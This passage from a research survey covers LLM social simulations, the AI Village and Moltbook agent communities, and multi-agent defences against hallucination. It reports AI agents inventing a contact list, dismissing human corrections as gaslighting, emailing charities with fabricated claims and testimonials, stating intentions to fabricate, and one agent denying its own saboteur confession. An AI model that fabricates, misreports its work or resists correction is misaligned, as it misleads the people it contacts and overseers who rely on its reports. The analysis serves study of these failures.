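*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that these problems are serious but solvable. Simulations could let researchers explore situations they cannot create in reality, such as a large policy change. They could also make research cheaper. The survey simulation with over 1,200 personas cost about $450 with GPT-4o and $100 with Gemini.

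The strongest evidence for simulated people comes from comparisons with real people. In one study of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects, after adjustment for measurement error. Another study built 1,052 agents from one- to two-hour interviews with real people. The agents predicted these people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. If a person repeats 80% of their answers after two weeks, their agent would get about 68% right.

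These results are compatible with the failures described above because they concern individual responses. The agents did not talk to one another, so their positivity could not build up and their errors could not spread. Accurate predictions of average effects also do not guarantee a realistic range of behaviour. Anthis and colleagues describe a game in which players pick a number from 11 to 20 and earn a bonus for choosing exactly one less than their opponent. Language models almost always chose 19 or 20, while people's choices varied widely, with a median of 17.

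The interview study suggests that interviews could improve weak personas. A demographic label such as "a 40-year-old Hispanic man" may prompt a stereotype, whereas an interview contains details that distinguish a person from others in the same group. Using interviews also reduced the largest gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. The poor results for short biographies in the survey simulation are consistent with this explanation, although no experiment has compared biography-based and interview-based personas in the same discussions.

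Anthis and colleagues also suggest asking a model to predict, as an expert, what a person would do instead of having it play that person. This could reduce the model's tendency to give pleasing answers. The method is easy to apply to a survey question but harder to use in a conversation, where the prediction has to become the agent's next message. A deeper problem is that a model may give humanlike answers for reasons no person would have, and then fail in a new situation. Matching existing surveys cannot rule this out.

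They conclude that researchers can already use simulations cautiously for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility can matter more than avoiding false positives. For example, a simulation could help a team choose which of 20 messages to test on real people. A poor choice would waste some effort, but the team would still discover the error in the human experiment. Ye and colleagues also accept exploratory use if researchers check more than one prompt, random seed and model. They ask for much broader tests before anyone uses a simulation to explain a social process, and the strictest tests before anyone uses one to inform policy.

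## Observations of running agent communities

Unlike the agents in the simulations described so far, those in the AI Village and on Moltbook do not represent people. They use real accounts and tools over weeks or months, and no researcher decides in advance which errors they will encounter. Researchers can therefore learn little about human societies from these communities, but they can learn what interacting agents do outside a fixed experiment. The AI Village is small and publishes detailed logs. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 100,000 of them within weeks, but outsiders can see little beyond their posts.

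### The contact list that never existed

AI Digest, a research initiative that tracks AI capabilities, started the AI Village in April 2025. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a memory file, and all share a group chat. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models pursued 16 open-ended goals that year, from raising money for charity to playing chess.

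In one early goal, four agents had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They ran on o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how they came to look for a list of contacts that did not exist:

1. o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people, which it had made up.
2. It told Sonnet to look up the list. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93".
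3. All four agents tried to recover the missing contacts for four days, although several people in the chat told them repeatedly that the list had never existed.
4. Opus tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. Sonnet added three venues, and o3 added some media outlets.

Each agent spent more than eight hours on the search, for a total of at least 32 hours. The agents eventually accepted that there was no list, and 23 people came to the event.

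Tekofsky attributes the spread to "sycophantic agreement", but simple trust explains it equally well. According to AI Digest's earlier account, the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and store them in memory. The empty file probably also helped, because it gave agents that found it some reason to think the contacts were lost rather than invented.

Memory can make a false belief harder to correct. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* reports that agents in the AI Village update their memory after every 40 actions and summarise it when it becomes too long. A summary may keep a conclusion and drop the doubts that came with it. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* describes a case in which the agents believed that their sign-up form had lost responses. A staff member told them that one agent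 had probably invented this and the rest had recorded it.

### Corrections that fail or are wrong

In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, most agents dropped a false claim when shown a fact-check notice. Repeated human corrections had much less effect in the contact-list case. One difference is that the notice came from the platform, while the Village's chat was open to any visitor. Some visitors gave useful advice and others urged the agents to look at cat pictures, so the agents could not safely believe everything they read there.

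Agents have also cited their own logs to reject corrections. Kozobarich describes a group that spent a day searching for another nonexistent document and then interpreted the human correction as gaslighting. The logs showed a search and a discussion, but neither was evidence that the document existed.

Agents also issue false corrections, so believing every correction would not solve the problem. *The Best Lack All Conviction* recounts how Claude Opus 4.5 reported answering a reader's comment, and a Claude Sonnet agent announced that the comment did not seem to exist. The comment was real, but Sonnet missed it because it had searched its own blog instead of Opus's.

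In a game that the Village ran in 2026, some agents were secretly saboteurs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accidentally revealed in the chat that it was one of them, then confidently denied having done so. Another agent produced the message with its timestamp, but some of the others could not find it. Although the record was correct and anyone could check it, the denial carried more weight, and the agent that had first noticed the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

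### False statements to outsiders

Mistakes in the Village can also reach people outside it. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists within two weeks. Most of the emails contained false claims. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

Some of these emails promoted an online tool for checking who qualifies for benefits. The charity Heifer International turned it down in separate replies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 told the group that Heifer had declined the tool but also "validated" it. In later emails, the agents claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, then that a senior director had tested it, and finally that the charity was deploying it globally. Opus 4.1 made this last claim even though its memory file contained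 the rejection it had received, next to Sonnet 4.5's account.

This apparent amplification along a chain of agents may have another cause. In the emails about a puzzle game, no colleague had supplied a false report, and most agents described the game accurately at first. After about five to ten emails, they began to invent testimonials from teachers and numbers of players. Writing many promotional messages may therefore be enough to produce exaggeration, with or without other agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro's emails were all truthful, but it sent only seven, which may have been too few for it to start inventing claims.

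Tekofsky avoids calling these statements lies, because nobody knows what the agents intended. Opus 4.1's reasoning contained no plan to deceive, but o3 often generated plausible placeholders when it could not find real data, and later treated them as genuine. If a memory summary omits the note that a name or number is a placeholder, an agent that invented it deliberately can later mistake it for real data.

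AI Digest then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning that models write before they act. It found 64 cases, about one per 1,700 summaries, in which an agent stated an intention to fabricate something and then did so, for example by reporting fake web addresses or actions it had never taken. The count excludes other false statements, such as those in the Heifer emails, and it may miss cases where a summary left out an intention stated in the full reasoning. Tekofsky had not noticed any such cases before this review, so casual reading of the logs is a poor way to rule them out.

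The worst of these failures came from models from early and mid-2025. By the end of that year, GPT-5.2 had not shown o3's habit of inventing resources, and Tekofsky found the newer agents generally more truthful.

### Persona and posts on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic-based communities, but officially only AI agents can take part. Most run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that prompts an agent at regular intervals to carry out a list of tasks.

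Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, collected a month of activity by 148,335 agents, including more than a million posts and three million comments. They tested whether agents wrote about the interests in their public profiles. A small language model turned each profile and each post or comment into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then calculated the cosine similarity,

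sim(d, x) = (d · x) / (|d| |x|),

where d is the vector for the profile and x the vector for the text. The value is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Only the 22% of agents with profiles of at least 50 characters qualified.

For comparison, Feng and colleagues paired profiles with texts by randomly chosen agents. The random pairs had a median similarity of 0.49, and 5% scored above 0.698. Among the real pairs, 5.8% of posts and 11.0% of comments scored above that. By this measure, posts matched their authors' profiles hardly better than chance, and comments matched somewhat better. The test is less informative if profiles are alike, and a later study found that 62% of agents described themselves in terms of AI or technology.

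The fit also weakened over time. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity of everything they had written so far fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Most of the drop occurred by day four. The total drop was small compared with the differences between agents, which had a standard deviation of about 0.18.

The drop was larger after agents' most upvoted posts. Across 9,214 agents, the average similarity between an agent's posts and its profile was 0.345 before that post and 0.256 after it, and similarity fell for 71% of the agents. Feng and colleagues interpret this as drift caused by upvotes. But similarity declined over time anyway, so splitting an agent's history at some other post might also show a drop. Comparing these agents with equally active ones that received few upvotes would help separate the two explanations.

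The platform's content also changed. Automated messages for creating a cryptocurrency token made up 57.2% of all posts in the dataset and 96% of those on 9 February. These messages are short pieces of code and resemble almost no profile. Keeping them in the persona analysis would make an agent whose owner set it to create these tokens appear to have lost its character.

A public profile also differs from a persona in a simulation. OpenClaw keeps an agent's personality instructions in a separate file, which researchers usually cannot see. An agent may follow that file closely while ignoring its one-line profile. MoltNet's measure is therefore looser than persona fidelity in the survey-based agents, whose assigned values the researchers knew.

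### Many comments, little conversation

Conversation can shift agents' values or beliefs only if the agents read and answer one another. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) examined the platform's first nine days and found that only 4.1% of 148,273 interaction pairs were reciprocal, meaning each agent had responded to the other. Most comments (88.8%) replied directly to a post, and no thread went deeper than four levels.

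Later data are similar. MoltNet has a reciprocity rate of 2.9%, and Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) found 3.3% over 40 days in *Form Without Function*. They cite rates of 22% to 60% for human platforms, although the 22% figure is for mutual following on Twitter rather than replies. They also found that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts.

Agents can still influence one another without replying. In Hashemi and colleagues' music market, agents herded after seeing only popularity counts. Low reciprocity mainly rules out influence through the repeated exchange of arguments found in debates.

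The platform's instructions may explain much of the shallowness. Agents regularly fetched a checklist from Moltbook, and until about 1 March this checklist did not tell them to look for replies to their own posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived versions of the instructions with the agents' activity. When new agents received strict limits on 8 February, their average number of actions on the first day fell from 32.9 to 4.0. After the checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed, daily posts fell by 48%. The instruction to answer replies had no visible effect within four days, so a missing instruction is probably not the whole explanation.

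Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community that matched their profile. This may reflect the instructions more than the agents' personas, because every posting example used the community called "general" and many agents may have copied it.

### How much of Moltbook was human

Moltbook became famous for agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and called for the end of humanity. People could easily have written or prompted such posts. Security researchers found that the platform's exposed database let anyone post as any agent, and that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents it claimed to have.

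Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from autonomous behaviour using the timing of agents' posts. An agent that follows a schedule should post at regular intervals, and human prompting should make the intervals irregular. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18, and intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.30. Li classified agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear.

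These percentages rest on the doubtful assumption that autonomous agents post regularly. An agent that checks Moltbook on schedule but posts after a random one in five checks has a coefficient of about 0.9 and counts as unclear. Moltbook also shortened the recommended interval between checks from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, in the middle of Li's study. An agent that posted ten times at the old interval and 40 times at the new one would have a coefficient of 1.17, so Li's method would classify it as human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

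Zerhoudi and colleagues interpret irregular timing the opposite way, as a sign of automation. Of the 100 most active agents still running near the end of their study, 99 acted irregularly, in bursts often less than a second apart. Irregular timing may therefore indicate either a person or a script.

Li tests the method mainly on the shutdown after the security breach, when all agents lost access and needed a person to restore it. Li reports that 87.7% of the agents that posted in the first six hours after it ended had irregular timing, and concludes that human-influenced agents returned first. But Li also writes that scheduled agents resumed before human operators did. Li gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, while the dates in the paper imply about 68.

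None of the six viral topics that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent, but only four of the topics' first authors had a usable timing record. If 15.3% of agents are autonomous, four picked at random would include none about half the time, so this is weak evidence that the famous posts were not spontaneous. The open database and the small number of owners are better reasons to doubt that the posts were spontaneous.

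Some coordination is much clearer. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all on one day. When several of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as numbered names or identical posts, in 13.7% of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded there were no bot farms because they found almost exactly one agent for each linked X account. But 71% of those X accounts had neither a picture nor a description, so one person could have created many of them.

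### Limits on causal claims

A change in Moltbook's posts can have several causes that outsiders cannot separate. An agent may have responded to another agent, or its owner may have prompted it, changed its instructions or switched its model. Measuring how susceptible agents are to each other's influence would require a record of what each agent read before it wrote, which the public data do not contain.

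The population also changes quickly. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five actions had stopped before the last two days of their study. The platform's overall tone can therefore shift when one group leaves and another arrives, even if no agent changes. Following the same agents for a week, as MoltNet does, avoids this problem but leaves out agents that quit sooner, which may have behaved differently.

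The Village has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its logs include the agents' memories and summaries of their reasoning, so a reader can trace a false claim to its source. But it runs only one copy of each model, with one history. If o3 started again with an empty memory, it might never invent a contact list. Staff and visitors also intervened during the early goals. Tekofsky therefore calls the Village's events "existence proofs", which show that a behaviour can occur but not how often it does.

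### What field observation adds to experiments

In most of the experiments on false claims, researchers chose the falsehood and told some agents to defend it. Nobody planted the contact list, which spread through an ordinary request between colleagues. An honest agent trying to help misunderstood an instruction and created an empty file that seemed to confirm the list. ManBench and the simulated web of Yu and colleagues contain persuasive arguments and false articles, but no file created by such a mistake.

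Errors also have more serious consequences when agents use real tools, because a false claim in an email can mislead a charity, while a wrong answer on a benchmark only lowers a score. And the Village ran long enough for agents to forget where a claim came from, which a five-round debate cannot reproduce.

Such observations can lead to controlled tests. In one Village goal, agents competed to play as many games as possible, told one another which games they were winning, and copied the successful choices. When AI Digest repeated the goal without shared messages, agents stayed with the first game they found. Sharing information had raised their scores because they readily accepted one another's reports, the same tendency that had sent four agents looking for 93 imaginary people. In a few other trials, a single agent was usually about as effective as the whole Village. Researchers could rerun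 the contact-list case in a similar way, giving new agents the false request with and without the empty file and counting how many begin to search.

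## Trials of methods against hallucination

In the AI Village, four agents spent days searching for a contact list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Researchers have tried to stop such errors before they spread by checking claims, discounting unreliable agents, changing how agents debate and training them to debate better. A plain vote among independent answers is the fairest standard for these methods, because it needs little computation and often beats ordinary debate. The methods in this section beat it by less than five percentage points, and most needed more computation or special preparation.

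### Defending a network under attack

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested a defence on six agents, two each running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The agents answered 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, and 500 from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge collection. Over five rounds, each agent read its neighbours' answers and wrote a new one. The main comparison used runs under attack, including some in which one or two compromised agents inserted false claims.

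The defence has four parts:

- **Outside verification.** A verifier splits each answer into single claims and marks the false ones. The share of false claims is the agent's hallucination rate, H.
- **Trust weighting.** In the final vote, an agent's answer has a weight of 1/(1 + λH). With λ = 5, an agent without false claims has a weight of 1, and an agent with 20% false claims has a weight of 0.5.
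- **Limits on communication.** An answer reaches a neighbour only with a certain probability. This probability rises with the author's confidence and position in the network, and falls if the two agents disagree.
- **Isolation.** If more than 20% of an agent's claims are false, the other agents stop receiving its answers.

The defence reduced the average hallucination rate from 0.118 to 0.072 and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. It also reduced the amplification factor, here the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first, from 1.34 to 1.08, so the hallucination rate still rose slightly during the discussion. Without an attack, accuracy was already 98.6% and rose only to 99.1% with the defence.

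Skipping the discussion worked almost as well as defending it. Agents answer independently in the first round, so stopping there without the defence amounts to a plain vote, which reached 86.4% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 0.082. With the defence, one round did better than five, reaching 88.1% accuracy with a hallucination rate of 0.068. Most of the defence's benefit after five rounds therefore came from preventing the discussion from making answers worse.

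Other simple changes worked about as well as the defence. Undefended agents in a ring, where each reads only its nearest neighbours, were right 84.2% of the time, compared with 84.1% for defended agents in a scale-free network, where a few agents have most of the connections. Running all six agents on DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised accuracy to 84.6% without any defence.

### What the reproduction number measures

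In epidemiology, the reproduction number is the average number of people whom one patient infects. Jamshidi uses it for the expected number of further adoptions caused by one false claim:

R = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j P_ij

Here N is the number of agents and P_ij is the probability that agent i adopts a claim from agent j. A false claim should spread if R is above 1 and die out if R is below 1. If six agents all read one another, each has five neighbours, so an average adoption probability of 0.216 gives R = 1.08 and a probability of 0.162 gives R = 0.81.

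The defence lowered R from 1.08 to 0.81, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because Jamshidi calculates the probabilities from confidence, disagreement and network position instead of counting how often agents adopted false claims. The published comparison even gives R = 0.34 for a single agent, which has no other agent to pass a claim to.

Errors do not necessarily decrease when R is below 1. The defended network had an R of 0.81 but an amplification factor of 1.08, and the undefended ring had an R of 0.86 but a factor of 1.18. Agents may have added new errors, which R does not count, while old ones died out.

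### How much depends on the verifier

Jamshidi also tested parts of the defence separately:

| Defence | Hallucination rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 81.2% |
| Isolation only | 0.104 | 82.9% |
| Trust weighting only | 0.097 | 83.6% |
| Verification only | 0.089 | 84.4% |
| Trust weighting and verification | 0.083 | 85.3% |
| Full defence | 0.072 | 86.7% |

Verification alone achieved 63% of the reduction in hallucination and 58% of the gain in accuracy. Its actual contribution is probably larger, because trust weighting and isolation both use the verifier's hallucination rates. No test shows how well the defence would work without a verifier, or how much the limits on communication contribute on their own.

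It is also unclear how verification works on its own. In the published algorithm, it only produces the scores used for weighting and isolation, so by itself it should not change any answer. The verifier may also send corrections to the agents, a step the published algorithm leaves out.

To test how accurate the verifier must be, Jamshidi randomly altered some of its verdicts. Accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.7% with 10% of verdicts altered, to 82.4% with 20%, and to 79.8% with 30%, which is below the undefended system's 81.2%. The hallucination rate with 30% altered was 0.119, so the whole benefit was lost. The unaltered verifier agreed with human annotators on 92.7% of 1,000 claims, which leaves some room for error, but not much.

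The full defence used about seven times as many tokens (words or parts of words) as a single agent and 17% more than the undefended group. It used fewer than verification alone, perhaps because isolated agents wrote less. However, these figures may cover only one round. The published count for the undefended group, 3,072 tokens, equals exactly six answers at the 512-token maximum, while thirty answers of typical length would use about 12,600.

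The paper's results are also inconsistent in places. In attacks through one compromised agent, the hallucination rate rose from 0.082 to 0.146 over five rounds, an amplification factor of 1.78, but the paper reports 1.28. The direction of the results is the same throughout, so these discrepancies mainly affect the size of the benefit.

### Four ways to improve a debate

Other researchers have tried to make debate itself more accurate. In theory, ordinary debate among similar agents neither raises nor lowers accuracy on average, so a better procedure has to favor right answers over wrong ones. The table compares four attempts with a plain vote. Each row uses different questions, so the rows are not comparable with one another.

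| Method | Model | Plain vote | Method | Computation for vote / method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse answers and stated confidence | Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 76.0% | 5 / 30 answers, plus training |
| Training by self-debate | Qwen3-8B | 56.7% | 61.6% | 5 / 10 answers, plus training |
| Debate only when unsure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.4% | 87.2% | 5,200 / 1,100 tokens |
| Complementary agents that verify answers | Qwen3-4B | 71.6% | 76.2% | 20 / 16 answers, plus selection of agents |

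### Diverse answers and stated confidence

Zhu and colleagues changed how a debate starts and what information agents exchange. They sampled ten candidate answers and kept five, chosen to include as many different answers as possible. Five agents then debated for four more rounds, and each gave its confidence from 0 to 10 with every answer.

Language models are often overconfident, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to give agents higher rewards for high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones. They also rewarded agents for answering correctly after reading the others' answers and confidence. During training, some agents stopped discussing their peers' reasoning and wrote only a final answer. The researchers responded by rewarding wording such as "I agree" and "skeptical", which agents can produce without weighing anyone's argument.

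On average across six benchmarks, the full method beat a vote by 1.7 points with Qwen2.5-7B and by 2.4 points with Llama-3.1-8B. The diverse start alone added only 0.7 and 1.1 points. On the full version of MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, it scored more than 2 points below the vote with both models.

A likely reason is that the selection discards repeated answers, and repetition makes a vote reliable. For example, if seven of ten candidates are right and the other three are wrong in different ways, the five selected answers include only two right ones.

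With the diverse start, the share of debates in which at least one agent began with the right answer rose from 79% to 91% for Qwen and from 74% to 90% for Llama. Overall accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, so agents must often have failed to recognise the right answer when they saw it.

Stated confidence also helped. To separate its effect from that of training, Zhu and colleagues trained other agents to choose among diverse answers without using confidence. The full method beat these agents by 2.0 points with Qwen and 0.9 with Llama. Llama's gain of 2.4 points over voting therefore consists of about 1.1 from the diverse start, 0.4 from training agents to choose and 0.9 from confidence. The full method produced 30 answers per question, while the vote used five, so a vote among 30 would be a fairer comparison.

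### Training models to judge conflicting answers

*Learning from Self-Debate* trains a model to choose between solutions directly. For each mathematics problem, the model writes eight solutions. The software selects one with the most common answer and one with the second most common, and presents them in random order. The model reads both and writes four or eight new solutions. In both stages, it receives a reward of +1 for each right answer and −1 for each wrong one, so it learns to solve problems alone and to judge disagreements.

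The researchers tested groups of five agents with one round of debate on four sets of mathematics problems. For models with 3, 4 and 8 billion parameters, debate raised accuracy above the same agents' vote by 1.7, 3.5 and 4.9 points. For models with similar training but no self-debate, the differences in accuracy were +0.8, +0.1 and −0.6 points.

These gains came almost entirely from three mathematics competitions with 30 or 40 problems each. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, debate changed the trained models' accuracy by +0.3, −1.1 and +0.2 points. Accuracy on the competitions rose in the early rounds of debate and then declined with more rounds.

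Self-debate training may be more useful for improving single models than debates. The trained 8-billion-parameter model reached 65.0% by voting alone, with 32 answers to each competition problem and four to each MATH500 problem. The debate reached 61.6% with ten answers to each problem. The comparison model reached 58.0% with the same number of votes as the trained model, so training improved the independent answers considerably.

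Part of this improvement may come from extra practice, because self-debate produces 50% to 100% more answers per training problem. The method also needs problems with known answers, so it would be harder to apply to a biography or a news summary, where no simple check can determine the reward.

### Debating only when unsure

To save computation, Yoa and colleagues designed a system in which a leader agent consults other agents only when it is unsure. The system estimates the leader's confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its final answer. If any token had a low probability, or the probability was spread over many alternatives, a critic criticizes the solution and the leader revises it. If the leader is still unsure, a helper gives hints, and an "expert" follows if necessary. Only the leader may state an answer, and all the agents can run on the same model.

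Yoa and colleagues tested this selective method on three sets of mathematics problems with two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1-mini. In the six comparisons, it scored between 0 and 2.2 points higher than a vote among seven answers and used 15% to 25% as many tokens. Ordinary debate used two to three times as many tokens as the vote and was less accurate in four of the six cases. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, the selective method scored 65.2% and the vote scored 62.7%.

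The researchers also made one comparison between the selective method and ordinary voting at nearly equal token use. They ran the selective method five times on each of 500 problems with Gemini and took a vote among the results. This reached 88.0% with 5,400 tokens per problem, while the ordinary vote reached 86.4% with 5,200. The difference is eight problems, so the comparison shows at least that the selective method does no worse with about the same number of tokens.

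GPT-4.1-mini scored 73.0% on problems of mixed difficulty but 79.8% on a set of only the hardest problems from the same collection, which casts some doubt on the scoring. The prompt required a plain number, but some answers in this collection are expressions, so the software may have marked some right answers as wrong, as happened in the earlier debate experiments of Choi and colleagues.

The evidence for the saving in tokens is stronger than for the gain in accuracy, but the saving depends on the model. Llama-3-8B was unsure more often, so the method still used about 70% as many tokens as the vote. Its accuracy was 32.9%, compared with 31.8% for the vote. Operators also need access to token probabilities to use the method.

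### Recovering a correct minority

A vote fails when only a minority has the right answer. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, call these cases recoverable headroom. They divide the gain from debate into three parts:

gain = recovered minority answers + newly found answers − damaged majority answers

One test used 300 exam questions. The agents' first vote gave the right answer to 217, and on another 35 at least one agent had the right answer but lost the vote. After debate, the agents got 16 of those 35 right, as well as two questions that no agent had solved at first, but they got six wrong that the vote had got right. The final score was 229 (217 + 16 + 2 − 6).

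To create more room for improvement, the researchers made up to 500 versions of one model by adding small random changes to its parameters. They selected four versions with complementary answers and instructed these agents to verify their previous answers against those of their peers in each round.

The theory describes how evidence for an answer could outweigh a majority, but the system still takes a majority vote after the debate and uses a judge only to break ties. The main comparison with plain voting did not use the judge. To affect the result, verification therefore has to lead enough agents to change their answers during the debate.

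With Qwen3-4B, the selected agents averaged 76.2% over eight sets of questions, and a vote among 20 answers averaged 71.6%. Most of this difference comes from 60 questions on morality, where the selected agents scored 63.3% and the vote 30.0%. Without these questions, the selected agents averaged 78.1% and the vote 77.5%.

The morality result is also unstable. Ordinary debate scored 50.0% on these questions in the main run but averaged 67.7% in five later runs, which did not include the vote. The evidence is better for OLMo-3-7B, which still beat the vote by 3.3 points when the morality questions were excluded. However, the vote was more accurate on both of its mathematics sets.

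Zhao and colleagues also tested parts of the system and found that discussion improved accuracy, while the explicit instruction to verify made almost no difference. Replacing that instruction with a normal request to compare solutions changed average accuracy by only 0.07 points. Using the judge immediately after the first answers added 0.36 points, and holding three rounds of discussion before the judge's step added another 2.07.

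A further experiment suggests that agents can nonetheless recognise good reasoning and do not respond only to how many peers support an answer. The researchers took right and wrong arguments of equal length and removed all mention of the answers they supported. On average, agents' odds of answering correctly were at least seven times as high after reading the right argument as after reading the wrong one.

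This approach requires access to a model's parameters and a large search before the first debate. With Qwen3-4B, the search took 27 to 110 GPU-hours per set of questions.

### When confidence is wrong

Several of these methods treat confidence as a sign of truth. Zhu and colleagues trained their agents to express confidence more accurately, but on difficult questions the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was still about 15 to 17 percentage points, down from 22 to 26. A right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about three quarters of the time.

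The method of Yoa and colleagues has a different weakness, because no other agent checks a confident answer. In their tests, answers with a probability of at least 0.99 were right 85.5% of the time, so roughly one in seven was wrong. If three quarters of all answers were this confident, about 11% of questions would get a wrong answer that no other agent had checked. Yoa and colleagues accept these errors in exchange for efficiency. They argue that debate would seldom correct them, since a confident model tends to keep its answer when challenged and its copies often make the same mistake.

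In Jamshidi's network, confidence can help errors spread because confident answers are more likely to reach other agents. GPT-5.3 had an average confidence of 90% but an accuracy of 78%. Isolating an overconfident agent can stop it from spreading errors, but only if the verifier detects enough of its false claims.

### When the verifier shares the mistake

Verification has a similar problem, because a verifier may share the writers' misconceptions, much as the LLM judges on Kohli's panel shared errors.

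Jamshidi's test with altered verdicts does not cover shared misconceptions, because its errors were random. A verifier that misses a false claim by chance may catch it when an agent repeats it in the next round, but it would miss a shared misconception every time.

High overall agreement with people does not rule out such a weakness either. Because only about 6.5% of the claims in the network were false, a verifier that missed half of these but judged every other claim correctly would still be correct on about 97% of claims. The human check also showed that the verifier found over 90% of the cases it was supposed to find, which partly addresses this problem.

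The defence reduced hallucination by 39% on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and by 38% on TriviaQA, so there is no sign that such misconceptions weakened it. But the algorithm calculates the hallucination rate from the verifier's own verdicts, so neither figure would include a misconception that the verifier shared. Accuracy also rose, by 6.7 and 4.7 points, which is better evidence if it was scored against the benchmarks' known answers.

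### Retrieving and checking evidence

Documents can give a verifier information that the writers lack, but none of the five trials above tests a group with separate agents for retrieving, drafting and checking. Jamshidi blames some of the verifier's mistakes on incomplete retrieval of evidence but also lists verification with retrieval as future work, so it is unclear what the verifier consulted.

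The network experiment includes KnowHalu, an existing method that checks claims against outside knowledge. It reached 84.1% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 0.089, almost the same as the verification part of Jamshidi's defence. An established checker may therefore provide much of the benefit without a new system for managing agents.

A fair trial of separate retrieving and checking agents would compare them with a single agent that can search the same documents and use as many tokens, whether for more searches or for checking its own draft. The single agent needs to be able to search because retrieval is useful even without multiple agents. In the chain experiments of Jamshidi and colleagues, one agent with retrieval was more accurate than three agents without it. If only the team could search, the trial would not show whether an improvement came from retrieval or from using separate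 agents.

### Losing true claims along with false ones

A method can lower the hallucination rate by removing information, as the chains did when they deleted or distorted true claims. Isolating an agent also risks losing true claims, because it removes everything the agent says. If 25% of an agent's claims are false, the agent exceeds Jamshidi's threshold, but the other 75% may be true and useful.

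Lowering the threshold from 20% to 10% raised the average number of isolated agents from 1.2 to 1.9 out of six. The hallucination rate fell from 0.072 to 0.061, which on its own would have made the stricter setting seem better, but accuracy also fell, from 86.7% to 84.1%.

The verifier may also reject many true claims because true claims are so common. Out of every 1,000 claims in the network, about 909 were supported and 65 were false. Jamshidi reports a false-positive rate of 4.1% and a false-negative rate of 5.7%. If a false positive is a true claim marked as false, the verifier would reject about 37 true claims and 61 false ones, so nearly four in ten rejected claims would be true. If a false positive is instead a false claim marked as true, the proportion would be higher.

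Debate can lose right answers even without a verifier. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues with Qwen3-4B, at least one of four agents had the right answer to 84.0% of questions at the start. After five rounds this share had fallen to 79.3%, so the group had lost a right answer on roughly one question in twenty. Over the same rounds, the share of unanimous groups rose from 66% to 96%. Average accuracy still improved by about two points.

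## Trials of methods to keep values stable

Methods against hallucination are all meant to produce true answers, but methods to keep values stable are meant to keep an agent either faithful to its persona or aligned with its designers' values. When the agent plays a selfish or prejudiced person, improving one can worsen the other.

### Training an agent to stay in character

A language model that plays a depressed patient often turns cheerful after a few kind words from the therapist. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, tried to correct this with training that rewards a model for staying in character. One model played a patient, a student or a chat partner with a detailed persona, and another played the therapist, teacher or second chat partner. An LLM judge measured consistency in three ways:

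- **Prompt-to-line:** the share of the agent's lines that fit its persona.
- **Line-to-line:** the share of lines that agree with everything the agent said earlier.
- **Question-and-answer:** how often the conversation and the persona description give the same answer to a question about the character, such as whether a patient avoids crowds.

An agent can be consistent with itself without matching its persona. When the small model Gemma-2-2B played students, 93% of its lines were consistent with all its earlier lines, but only 51% fit the persona.

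Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B using prompt-to-line consistency as the reward for each line. Consistency rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% for patients and 20.6% for students, more than with two other training methods. These must be relative gains, because the model's scores before training were 0.62, 0.66 and 0.82 out of 1. If those scores are the right starting point, the trained model reached about 0.98, 0.90 and 0.99.

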